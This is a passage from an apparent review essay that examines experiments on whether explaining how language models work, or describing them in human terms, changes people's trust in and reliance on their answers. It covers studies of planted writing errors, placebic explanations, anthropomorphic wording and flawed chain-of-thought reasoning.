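The pilot study, with eight people, found the opposite. Of the suggestions accepted by those who had learned only how to use the tool, 22% were faulty, compared with 11% for those who had learned the mechanism. Rismani and colleagues used this gap to calculate how many people the main study needed, so they designed it to detect a large effect in the opposite direction from the one they found. Eight people is too few to conclude anything from, but the reversal suggests how much writers differ from one another, and another group might well produce a different result.

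The use-only group also had more native English speakers (16 of 24, or 67%) than the mechanism group (10 of 24, or 42%). This difference could have arisen by chance (p = .082), but it matters in a test of spotting bad grammar. People writing in a second language may be more likely to miss a wrong verb ending and to make mistakes of their own. Participants typed around 60% of the text in the letters themselves, and Grammarly checked all of it.

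When Rismani and colleagues adjusted for native language, the difference between the videos was no longer significant, either for faulty suggestions accepted per word (p = .073) or for the share of accepted suggestions that were faulty (p = .132). Native language had no significant effect either, though a study of 48 people would have detected only a large one. They reported adjusted results for accepted suggestions but not for the total number of errors in the letters, the measure they had chosen in advance.

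The videos also differed in length. The one on use ran for just under 4 minutes and the one that added the mechanism ran for almost 9, so the second group may have started writing with less patience. In a quiz after the videos, everyone in the use-only group correctly answered whether CoAuthor relies on AI, but 21% of the mechanism group did not. Interviews showed that they all knew it did, and Rismani and colleagues suspect that some had misread the question, perhaps partly because of the longer video. If they were skimming by then, they may have skimmed CoAuthor's suggestions too. A third group that watched a nine-minute video on an unrelated subject would have helped to show whether the length mattered.

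The quiz also casts doubt on what the longer video taught. The question closest to the next-word explanation was whether CoAuthor suggests a likely continuation of the last sentence. In the mechanism group 92% got it right, but so did 75% of the other group, and this difference was not significant (p = .125). Most people apparently knew or guessed it already. The clear differences were on two details of the software:

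- 79% of the mechanism group knew that the program filters the model's suggestions before showing them, compared with 21% of the other group.
- 67% knew that the instruction box and the main text go to the same model, compared with 25%.

The first of these could explain the result by itself. A writer who hears that a program filters its suggestions might reasonably assume that it removes the bad ones, when it removed duplicates and blocked content. Nobody tested this explanation, but if it is right, the lesson misled people about one safeguard, and understanding in general had little to do with the result.

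Finally, GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and even then the researchers had to plant the mistakes. For users of current models, the greater risk is a false statement in perfect English, which nobody can spot by reading carefully. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that knowing the mechanism makes people more careful, but only weak evidence that it makes them less careful.

### The feeling of understanding

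Psychologists have found several ways an explanation can satisfy people more than it should. The experiments described below did not use language models, so applying their results to language models is an extrapolation.

The best known is the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002:

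1. They taught people to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. People rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step account of how four of these work, with each step causing the next.
4. They answered a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
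5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to write an explanation. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One likely cause is that people confuse being able to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker. They want to know which button to press, not about short-range radio waves. Someone who gets good results from a chatbot every day could easily mistake their skill with it for knowledge of when it fails.

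According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding of something when someone has just explained it to them, as in an online video. Many people learn about language models this way. The Estonian students may also have overestimated their understanding, since they felt they had learned how ChatGPT works but judged its answers no better.

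But neither the Estonian researchers nor Rismani and colleagues asked participants to explain the model and then rate their understanding again, so their studies can't show whether anyone had this illusion. It's also unclear whether the illusion would make people who have learned the mechanism do worse, because people who have learned only how to use a tool can have it too. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure could easily be added to lessons, though. Instead of only watching a video, learners could write out how a model gets from a question to an answer and find the steps they can't explain.

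### The appeal of irrelevant detail

People may also find an explanation more convincing because it mentions smaller parts or more basic processes, even when these add nothing. In a 2008 study, Weisberg and colleagues gave people good explanations of psychological findings and bad ones that only restated the finding, with or without irrelevant information about the brain. People without training in neuroscience preferred the versions that mentioned the brain, and this information improved their opinion of the bad explanations most.

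Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, looked for the same preference in six fields, from physics to social science. One example concerned why male anole lizards bob their heads faster when another male is nearby. A bad explanation was that the lizards are looking for mates and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The version with added detail also mentioned that aggressive behaviour is associated with higher testosterone. Experts confirmed that such additions explained nothing more. Hopkins and colleagues kept all versions of an explanation within four words of the same length.

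The 259 participants rated explanations from −3 to 3. Those who read versions with lower-level detail rated them 1.26 on average, and those who read the plain versions rated them 1.04. This effect was small compared with the difference between good explanations (1.76) and bad ones (0.53), so people could mostly tell them apart. But among the participants recruited online, the added detail raised the average for bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99 and hardly changed the average for good ones (from 1.71 to 1.80).

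People can easily mistake the next-word explanation for a reason to trust a particular answer. For example, "It suggested this diagnosis because it calculated the most likely next words" may sound like support for the diagnosis, but it applies equally to a wrong one.

However, Hopkins and colleagues asked people to judge explanations, not to decide whether to act on a machine's answer, and liking an explanation of a tool is different from relying on the tool. The effect also reversed for social science, where explanations with psychological detail scored 0.90 and those without it scored 1.13. A chatbot is a machine that many people treat as a conversation partner, so it is hard to predict whether the effect would hold or reverse for explanations of chatbots.

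The effect may not be real, or may have faded. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce it in three preregistered online experiments with similar and sometimes identical materials. Of the psychological effects that might explain Rismani and colleagues' result, this one now has the weakest support.

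A simpler preference for longer explanations may matter more. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* summarizes earlier research that found this tendency, along with a preference for explanations that add an empty label for the thing explained. Rismani and colleagues' mechanism video was more than twice as long as the other, and that alone might have made the tool seem better documented and easier to use.

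### Explanations with nothing in them

If length or a label can make an explanation more satisfying, people may respond partly to simply being given an explanation. In a 1970s experiment, Langer and colleagues asked people at a library's copying machine to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when told the researcher was in a rush, and 93% agreed when told only that the researcher had to make copies, which didn't explain the need to go first.

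Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea on software. They asked 30 people to use a mock-up of a diet app to plan a day's meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight. Salad was her least favorite food, but she would eat it if avoiding it would affect her results too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the app was, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the recommendation would work best "since it was calculated by the algorithm".

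| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they understood how it had processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The second row is the most relevant to lessons about language models. Eight of the ten people who had learned nothing about the algorithm felt that they understood how it worked. An explanation can produce that feeling without containing any information, and some of the trust seems to come with the feeling.

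The groups were tiny, every participant had a background in IT, and Eiband and colleagues did not run significance tests. Choosing the salad wasn't clearly a mistake, since it was supposed to help the mother lose weight. The study therefore shows that people followed a recommendation more often, but not that they relied on it too much. The stakes were low, and Eiband and colleagues leave open whether an empty explanation would sway people in high-risk decisions, such as medical ones.

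Another experiment found the reverse. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people decide with an AI system's help whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who saw bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the system had reached its prediction, were less likely to follow it than those who saw no explanation. People have opinions about songs, and participants tended to stick with their own intuitions. A bad explanation may reassure people who have no view of their own but put off those who can see that it is bad. If so, empty explanations of language models would do the most harm on subjects users know little about, which are often the ones they ask about.

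Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, because otherwise they can't attribute an effect to the explanation's content. Few of the lessons on language models have been tested this way. The test of the role-playing tutorial came close, using a control video that lowered trust about as much as the tutorial did.

### A case where the mechanism helped

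The evidence Rismani and colleagues had from AI systems pointed towards a benefit. For *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built an internet radio service called AuPair, which chose songs from a library of more than 36,000. Listeners could correct it by rating songs, asking for something more energetic, or telling it to prefer or avoid music that fitted a description. All 62 participants had a 15-minute tutorial on these controls. Thirty were also taught for 15 minutes how the system worked, including how it determined that two artists were similar. Everyone then used it at home for five days.

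The extra tutorial improved people's understanding of the system. They scored higher than the others on a comprehension test at the start (p = .004) and again five days later (p < .001). By the end of the study, 73% of them (22 of 30) had become more confident with computers in general, compared with 50% of the others (16 of 32).

The practical benefits were less clear. People who had the extra tutorial were not significantly more satisfied with the songs they got (p = .129). Those whose understanding improved most during the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the system had been worth the effort (p = .041), and they spent less time on it. These links are weak, with improvement in understanding accounting for about 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found the effort. Adjusting the system may also have improved people's understanding, rather than the reverse. Kulesza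 and colleagues think this unlikely because more adjusting went with more improvement only among people who had taken the extra tutorial.

Using AuPair made the participants who had not been taught how it chose songs more confident that they understood it, even though their test scores did not significantly improve. On the first day they rated their certainty at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for the group that had been taught. By the fifth day their rating had risen to 5.25, close to the other group's 5.3. Withholding the mechanism therefore doesn't protect people from false confidence, and someone who has used a chatbot for a year without any lesson may be just as sure that they understand it as someone who has watched a video about how it works.

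AuPair was much simpler than a language model, and it could not give a wrong answer, only a song the listener disliked. People therefore could not over-rely on it, and extra confidence could only help, by encouraging them to adjust the system. With CoAuthor, the same confidence could lead people to let mistakes through.

Using the two tools well also took different skills. Knowing how AuPair compared artists helped a listener choose a rare, specific term such as "Merseybeat" over a broad one such as "oldies", but knowing how CoAuthor produced its suggestions didn't help a writer notice a misspelt word. Understanding the mechanism may be more useful for steering a system than for checking it. A person who knows that a language model continues the text in front of it can see why a vague question gets a vague answer, but can't tell from that whether a date in the answer is wrong.

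## What do descriptions in human terms do to trust?

Critics of AI marketing often say that words such as "thinks", "knows" and "reasons" make people rely on models too much. If so, describing a model as a reasoning agent is riskier than describing it as a next-word predictor, because it encourages people to expect from it what they would expect from a capable person. Researchers use the term "anthropomorphism" for attributing human traits to something that isn't human.

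The critics are right only if describing a model in human terms changes what people think of it and so raises their trust. The added trust must then lead people to accept more answers, and too many of those extra answers must be wrong. Most of the relevant experiments go no further than asking people to rate their trust, and the few that do have more mixed results than the critics suggest.

### Pitches with and without human terms

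In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested how the wording of a description affects trust. One of them, Emily Bender, co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper and has long argued for plainer descriptions of AI, so the team had no obvious reason to want the result they got.

The researchers invented 16 products and arranged them in eight pairs of the same type, such as two self-driving vehicles or two online health checks. They wrote two short pitches for each product, one with four or five human-like phrases of a single kind and one with technical phrases in their place. For each pair, participants read the human-like pitch for one product and the technical pitch for the other, assigned at random, and picked the product they would be more likely to trust as a user. In a second study with new participants, the researchers moved each kind of human-like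 phrase to different products.

| Kind of wording | Human-like example | Plain version | Chose human-like, study 1 | Chose human-like, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | An app "understands" your tastes in food | It "creates a model of" them | 56.5% | 49.8% |
| Acting independently | A bus "picks" the safest route | Its systems calculate the route from traffic data | 47.3% | 55.0% |
| Biology | Court software has a "brain" with "digital neurons" | It has a processor and algorithms | 47.6% | 49.2% |
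| Conversation | You "talk" to a language tutor and it "speaks" back | You "input" speech and it "outputs" speech | 51.6% | 51.1% |

Across both studies, the 954 participants chose the product described in human terms 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51% (p = .14). When the researchers asked which product would give its users better output, the share was again 51%. If we treat the choices as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first 51% is about 49.6% to 52.4%, so a few human-like words had at most a small average effect on what people chose.

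The wording about thinking is closest to the reasoning-agent explanation, and it had a significant advantage across the two studies combined (53.3%, p = .02). But all of that advantage came from the first study, where the wording described apps for restaurants, investments, budgeting and email. In the second study, it described tutoring and shopping apps and had no advantage. People still preferred the human-like pitches for the original four apps, even though these pitches now described acting instead of thinking. Something about those apps or their pitches seems to have mattered more than the suggestion of a mind. The plain versions may simply have read worse, because they used awkward phrases such as "dining inclinations".

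Plain wording also misled some people. One participant said they would trust an email app with their data "more than any AI", apparently without realising that its "automatic pattern matching" was AI. Another expected a legal product to be more accurate because they thought it didn't use neural networks, but Inie and colleagues had only renamed them "weighted networks". A technically careful description can therefore raise trust by hiding what kind of product it is. The next-word explanation could also raise trust among people who dislike "AI" but don't mind autocomplete.

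The study has several weaknesses as a test of over-reliance. The products didn't exist and nobody used them, so the choices don't show whether people would have accepted wrong answers. Participants who distrusted both products still had to pick one, and many picked whichever would do less damage if it failed. Someone who would let an AI drive freight but not passengers would choose the truck however the pitches were worded, and such choices make any effect of the wording harder to detect. The plain pitches also kept other kinds of human-like language. Finally, participants had formed opinions over years of hearing about thinking machines, which an 80-word pitch was unlikely to undo.

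### Expectations before use and opinions after it

A description can also affect people differently once they have tried the product. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), participants planned a holiday with a travel chatbot. Before starting, some read that the bot was modelled after a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", others read that it was modelled after a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", and a control group got no comparison. The bot was actually one of five customer-support workers, who did not know which description the participant had read. The analysis covered the 140 people who hadn't guessed that they were talking to a human.

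| Average rating, out of 5 | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the task | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the task | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |

People who expected less liked the bot more, although everyone got the same service. Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, the idea that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. In a second experiment with more comparisons, people's intention to keep using the bot was weaker when the comparison made it sound more competent.

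The flattering comparisons also raised expectations very little. People in the control group expected a usability of 2.99, almost as high as those who had read about a professional or an executive. Most of the difference came from the comparisons to a toddler and a teenager, which lowered expectations. If people already assume that a chatbot is competent, telling them that it thinks like an expert may not raise their expectations much.

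All four comparisons were in human terms, but they pushed opinions in different directions depending on the kind of person. A company still has good reason to choose an impressive comparison, because in a third experiment people were keener to try systems that sounded competent and warm. The company would gain users this way, though they might then be disappointed.

If contrast works the same way for mechanistic explanations, the next-word explanation could backfire. Someone who has heard that ChatGPT is only a fancy autocomplete, and then watches it plan a good trip, may be more impressed than someone who expected a thinking machine. Khadpe and colleagues did not test this. They measured people's opinions and intentions but did not check whether anyone accepted a bad recommendation, so their study shows an effect on attitudes and provides no evidence about reliance or accuracy.

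Warmth had a different effect from competence. People were more willing to cooperate with the bot when its description suggested a warm character. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) found something similar when they told different users of one chatbot that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Those who came to see it as caring rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, though these ratings, again, don't measure reliance. People may judge a chatbot against a description of it as competent, because they can check its competence, while a description of it as kind affects how they interpret everything it writes.

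### Descriptions that people do not take in

Sometimes a description hardly changes expectations. In *AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), 64 people had to say which of two letters had flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. The researchers told them that an AI system would adjust the pace of the task to their stress, measured through electrodes on their fingers. No such system existed. One group read that the system was reliable and had improved earlier users' performance. The other read that it was risky to use, had made performance worse and had increased stress.

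Both groups thought the system helped, and the description made no clear difference to how much. On average, people estimated that they would get, or had got, 142 of 200 letters right with the AI on and 130 with it off. They did slightly better when they believed it was on, getting 90.1% right instead of 89.4% and responding 7 milliseconds faster, but those gains are too small to matter in practice. Only 27 of the 64 people said afterwards that they had fully believed in the system.

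The negative description may have failed because people skimmed it. In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative version and answered questions about it. Those who could continue whatever they answered expected to get about 20 more letters right out of 200 with the AI than without it. Those who had to answer every question correctly before continuing expected only about 3 more, which is not clearly different from zero. But this second group still expected the AI to make them faster and improve their overall performance, even though they had just shown that they understood a description to the contrary.

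A line under a chat window saying that the model only predicts words, or that it reasons, may therefore have little effect, because many users won't read it closely and those who do already have firm beliefs about AI. But Kloft and colleagues' participants had no advice to accept or reject, so the results concern what people expect from AI in general, not how they treat a particular answer.

### Crediting a model with intelligence or with feelings

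People may draw different conclusions from "it thinks" than from "it feels". Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, separated the two and measured reliance directly. They asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten related to intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and memory, and ten to experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average ratings were 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience, so participants mostly saw ChatGPT as intelligent but with little capacity to feel.

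The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they were told was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The choices came from people who had answered the questions earlier, which let the researchers control how good the advice was.

People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to switch to its answer when it disagreed with theirs (p < .001). Those who credited it with more experience, meaning the capacity to feel, were slightly less likely to switch (p = .042). Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people see an emotional machine as volatile or biased, at least on questions of fact. On a question about a marriage or a bereavement, people might trust it more if they thought it could feel.

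Fifty-seven percent of participants thought there was some possibility that ChatGPT has conscious experiences. The more conscious they thought it was, the more they said they trusted its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not take more of its advice, and if anything took slightly less (−0.10).

The advice barely changed people's accuracy, which went from 62.7% to 63.1%, because it was only about as accurate (62.5%) as their own answers. When people disagreed with the advice, they switched to it 58% of the time. These averages imply that they switched in about 60% of the cases where the advice was right and 57% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.07, meaning they could barely tell good advice from bad.

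People who credited the model with intelligence therefore relied on it more. In this task, switching to its advice more often would not change average accuracy, because the advice was right in about half of the cases where the person and the model disagreed.

Colombatto and colleagues didn't change anyone's beliefs, so past experience could easily explain the link between seeing ChatGPT as intelligent and taking its advice. Someone who has had good answers from it for a year has reason to do both. The study therefore doesn't show that describing a model as intelligent would make people rely on it more, but it does suggest which human terms are worth testing.

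### Voices, pronouns and manner

A model's voice or choice of words can also make it seem human, even if nobody describes it that way. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues showed 2,165 American adults the same 20 answers to questions on health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Half only read the answers, while the rest also heard a synthetic voice. The answers began either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

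Adding the voice made the system seem more human by less than a point on a 25-point scale. People who heard it also rated the answers as more accurate, even though the text was identical. Critics worry about this kind of distortion. But the voice did not significantly affect how trustworthy people found the system overall, or whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere.

The pronoun "I" had even less effect, and did not make the system seem more human or more trustworthy. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate, for no obvious reason. Critics sometimes propose that chatbots stop calling themselves "I", but this experiment gives little reason to expect that to have much effect. However, one word in an opening phrase is a weak test compared with a chatbot that talks about itself for an hour.

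In the experiment, people who saw the system as more human rated it as more trustworthy. This correlation doesn't show that one caused the other, especially since the human-likeness questionnaire included an item on competence.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied warmth and competence separately in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show low, medium or high levels of each, and 58 people, most of them young adults, chatted with every combination. Going from the lowest to the highest warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points out of 7 and trust by 0.6. Going from the lowest to the highest competence raised trust by 2.3 points but had no significant effect on human-likeness (p = .232).

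So making a chatbot seem much more human can raise trust only a little, and other changes can raise trust a lot without making it seem more human. Another 57 people chatted with versions that varied in empathy. Replies that showed understanding of what the user was going through raised trust by about half a point, while replies that expressed shared feelings didn't raise it, although both made the chatbot seem more human.

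Participants may have used good judgement in trusting the more competent version, since a model told to be less capable and coherent probably gives worse answers. They may also have been responding to a confident, well-organised style, which a model can produce just as easily when it is wrong. Kadambi and colleagues asked only for ratings, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

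### The comparisons people make for themselves

Most people form an idea of AI long before any researcher gives them one. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) reports how nearly 12,000 Americans completed the sentence "AI is like..." between May 2023 and August 2024. The researchers sorted the answers into 20 groups. The most common were a tool and a brain, with about 10% each, followed by a search engine (9%) and an assistant (8%). Only 0.5% of people called it a thief.

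They then used language models to score each answer for warmth, competence and human-likeness. The human-likeness score estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". One respondent gave the next-word explanation, describing a computer that predicts the next word with "no understanding". That answer scored below zero for competence and, oddly, above zero for warmth, so the scores for single answers are rough.

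Apart from how often people used AI, the best predictors of their trust in it were how warm and competent their comparisons made it seem. How human the comparisons made it seem also predicted trust, but less strongly. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more, while those who compared it to a thief trusted it less, even though a thief is human. Demographics, use of AI and the date of the survey explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the comparisons and their scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness raised this to 21%.

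Over the survey period, the share of human-like comparisons rose by 34% and average perceived warmth by 41%, while average perceived competence fell by 8%. People compared AI less often to computers and search engines and more often to teachers, friends and assistants. Cheng and colleagues worry that warm, human-like ideas of AI will lead people to trust it more than they should. Their data make this hard to judge, because they surveyed different people each month, once each, and someone who already trusts AI may choose a flattering comparison for that reason. They also didn't measure whether anyone relied on a wrong answer. Kadambi and colleagues' experiment suggests that the growth in warmth would raise trust only slightly, and that the fall in perceived competence might cancel out that increase.

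### Reading a model's reasoning

Users also encounter the reasoning-agent explanation when a model writes out steps before its answer, because the steps make the model look like something that thinks. The steps also give users something to check, so they could help users tell correct answers from wrong ones.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people check such steps. Each of 800 Americans saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had either removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar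 judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement, out of 7 | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People could tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning fairly well when the flaw was a contradiction or an invented detail, but less well when a step was missing. The percentages give a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for missing steps. When Park and colleagues examined the unaltered reasoning of six models on similar scenarios, missing steps were by far the most common flaw, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of cases. Some of these steps may be too obvious for a reader to need. Even so, the summaries of reasoning that companies such as OpenAI show their users leave steps out by design, which must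 make gaps in the logic even harder to notice.

People who reported an error in flawed reasoning rated their trust in the system at 1.99 on average. Those who missed the error rated it at 3.12, almost the same as people who had read sound reasoning. So showing the reasoning can lower trust when it should be lower, but only for readers who notice the error.

Whether people noticed a flaw depended partly on the model's verdict. When the verdict matched the accepted answer for the scenario, 4% of people reported an error in sound reasoning and 31% noticed a missing step. When the verdict was the opposite, 27% and 48% did. Park and colleagues interpret results like these as a sign that people examine reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. But people seem instead to have needed less evidence to call reasoning faulty when they disliked its conclusion. This fits the figures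 better because people were actually better at telling reasoning with a missing step from sound reasoning when the verdict was the accepted one (d′ = 1.25) than when it was the opposite (d′ = 0.56). The lower threshold may sometimes have been justified, because an argument that reaches the wrong moral verdict probably contains a mistake, even if it has none of the planted flaws.

The tone of the reasoning also had an effect. Park and colleagues added words such as "definitely" to some versions and "might" to others. When the reasoning was hedged, 50.4% of people reported an error, compared with 40.5% when it sounded confident. Agreement and trust stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize the reasoning less. However, these percentages appear to include people who read sound reasoning, so part of the difference could be fewer false alarms.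 The effect was largest for missing steps, which supports the researchers' conclusion because those are the flaws readers have to look for.

Errors were hard to spot in this test because moral questions about a photograph seldom have an answer people can look up. Readers had only the reasoning and their own intuitions to go on, whereas a user with a bug in a program can run the code. But the researchers also made errors easier to spot by asking everyone directly whether the reasoning contained one, which few people ask themselves when skimming a chatbot's reply. People would probably notice fewer flaws in ordinary use. Agreement is also not quite the same as reliance, because nobody in the study had to act on the verdict.

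Everyone in the experiment saw some reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether people would have judged the verdicts better or worse without it. It also can't separate the effect of seeing the steps from the effect of thinking that the model reasons. To test the word "reasoning" alone, researchers would have to give two groups identical answers, tell only one group that the model is a reasoning model, and count how many right and wrong answers each group accepted.

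## Can people predict where a model will succeed, and does its presentation matter?

Most of the experiments so far showed people an answer and measured whether they accepted it. But users first choose which tasks to give a model, and a bad choice can leave them worse off than if they hadn't used it. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 made management consultants less productive when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities.

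Nobody can try a model on everything, so people have to predict how it will do on new tasks from the few they have seen it do. They tend to judge it as they would a person, expecting it to do worse on tasks that people find harder. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection. It works well as long as the model fails on the same tasks as people, which some models do much more than others.

### Generalising from one answer to another

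Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such predictions. They asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had done on a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of tests for language models, and ranged from law and chemistry to tracking football players who swap positions. Each person judged 15 pairs of questions.

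In a pilot survey, most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. Few people would expect a model to be better at arithmetic because it knew something about a television sitcom. To avoid collecting thousands of such responses, Vafa and colleagues ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and showed more of those pairs in the next stage. The data are therefore good for studying how people generalise but of little use for estimating how often they do it in everyday use.

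People generalised in consistent ways. Given one new pair of questions that had changed people's minds and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. A simple formula based only on whether the model's earlier answer was right did so 60% of the time. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their minds after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. It also predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, while a wrong one would be more likely to lower their expectations. One person explained their change of mind by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

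These inferences seem to work better for predicting people than for predicting models. In a smaller survey on school chemistry and logic puzzles, Vafa and colleagues mixed answers from humans and language models without saying which were which. When the answers came from humans, the next answer was right more often when respondents were more confident that it would be. Their confidence was a less reliable guide when the answers came from a model. Respondents did not know which they were judging, so they can't have been applying a special theory of AI.

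### Why a stronger model can do worse on the tasks people give it

Vafa and colleagues give an example in which this makes a better model less useful. One model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. Another can also answer every question on multivariable calculus, but it fails on single-variable calculus, which people find easier. The second model is at least as good on every question. Suppose users work out that the first model can only do arithmetic, but the second model's success at multivariable calculus convinces them that it can do all mathematics. They then give the first model only arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right, but if they give the second model all three kinds of question in equal numbers, it gets a third wrong.

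To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them against the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. If b is the predicted belief that the model will be right, from 0 to 1, the score for a question is

b if the model is right, and α(1 − b) if it is wrong

where α is how much a mistake matters compared with a right answer. Someone who thinks a mistake is 99 times as bad as a right answer is good should use the model only when they are at least 99% sure of it, because the threshold is α/(1 + α). The scores below are averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

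| Model | Used when 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the differences in the last column are tiny, and the scoring puts strong models at a disadvantage. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is close to the average doubt people would have had about those answers. On that reading, people would have been roughly 63% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% confident in Alpaca's. The score gives GPT-4 almost no credit for giving fewer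 wrong answers, which is what a cautious user would care about most.

The beliefs were also BERT's estimates from a survey about unnamed models, not the beliefs of people who had used GPT-4. The example proves that a stronger model can do worse once people choose its tasks, but the data show only that GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to predict than a much weaker model's.

### Expecting one general ability

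In the calculus example, people go wrong because they assume that a model that is good at one task will be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that people assume this more about AI than about other people. The study's 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose language models that scored about as well as the human partners on each topic. Two-thirds of the participants saw the real scores after each estimate.

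People who never saw the scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more. Feedback narrowed this gap, but after 15 sets of results, people still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate human partners.

Participants noticed that their partners were better at some topics than others, but they expected an AI that did well or badly on one topic to do similarly on the rest, much more than they expected this of a person. The actual pattern across topics was similar for both. With the less accurate AI systems, people lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round. Their estimates for mathematics and video games had already been too low, so disappointment with other topics made those estimates less accurate.

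This habit could lead people to rely on a model too much or too little. A user who has seen a model write good code may trust its legal advice too readily, and one who has seen it miscount letters in a word may stop using it for code. But Kelly and colleagues ran their experiment in January 2023 with question-answering models that most participants had probably never encountered. People who use a chatbot every day see many more of its answers, though they seldom get a score for each subject.

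### Why failing an easy task counts so much

Dreyfuss and Raux's theory explains why some results change people's expectations more than others. The first of its two parts, the ability model, describes how people judge one another and resembles the models that examiners use to score standardised tests. In this model, each person or machine has a single level of ability in a subject, θ, and each task has a level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty.

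A further condition concerns what success and failure reveal. Take a strong candidate with ability θ′ and a weak one with ability θ. The ratio of their chances of success,

p(θ′, δ) / p(θ, δ)

has to grow as the task gets harder, so a success on a hard task is better evidence of high ability. For failures to work the same way, the ratio of their chances of failing,

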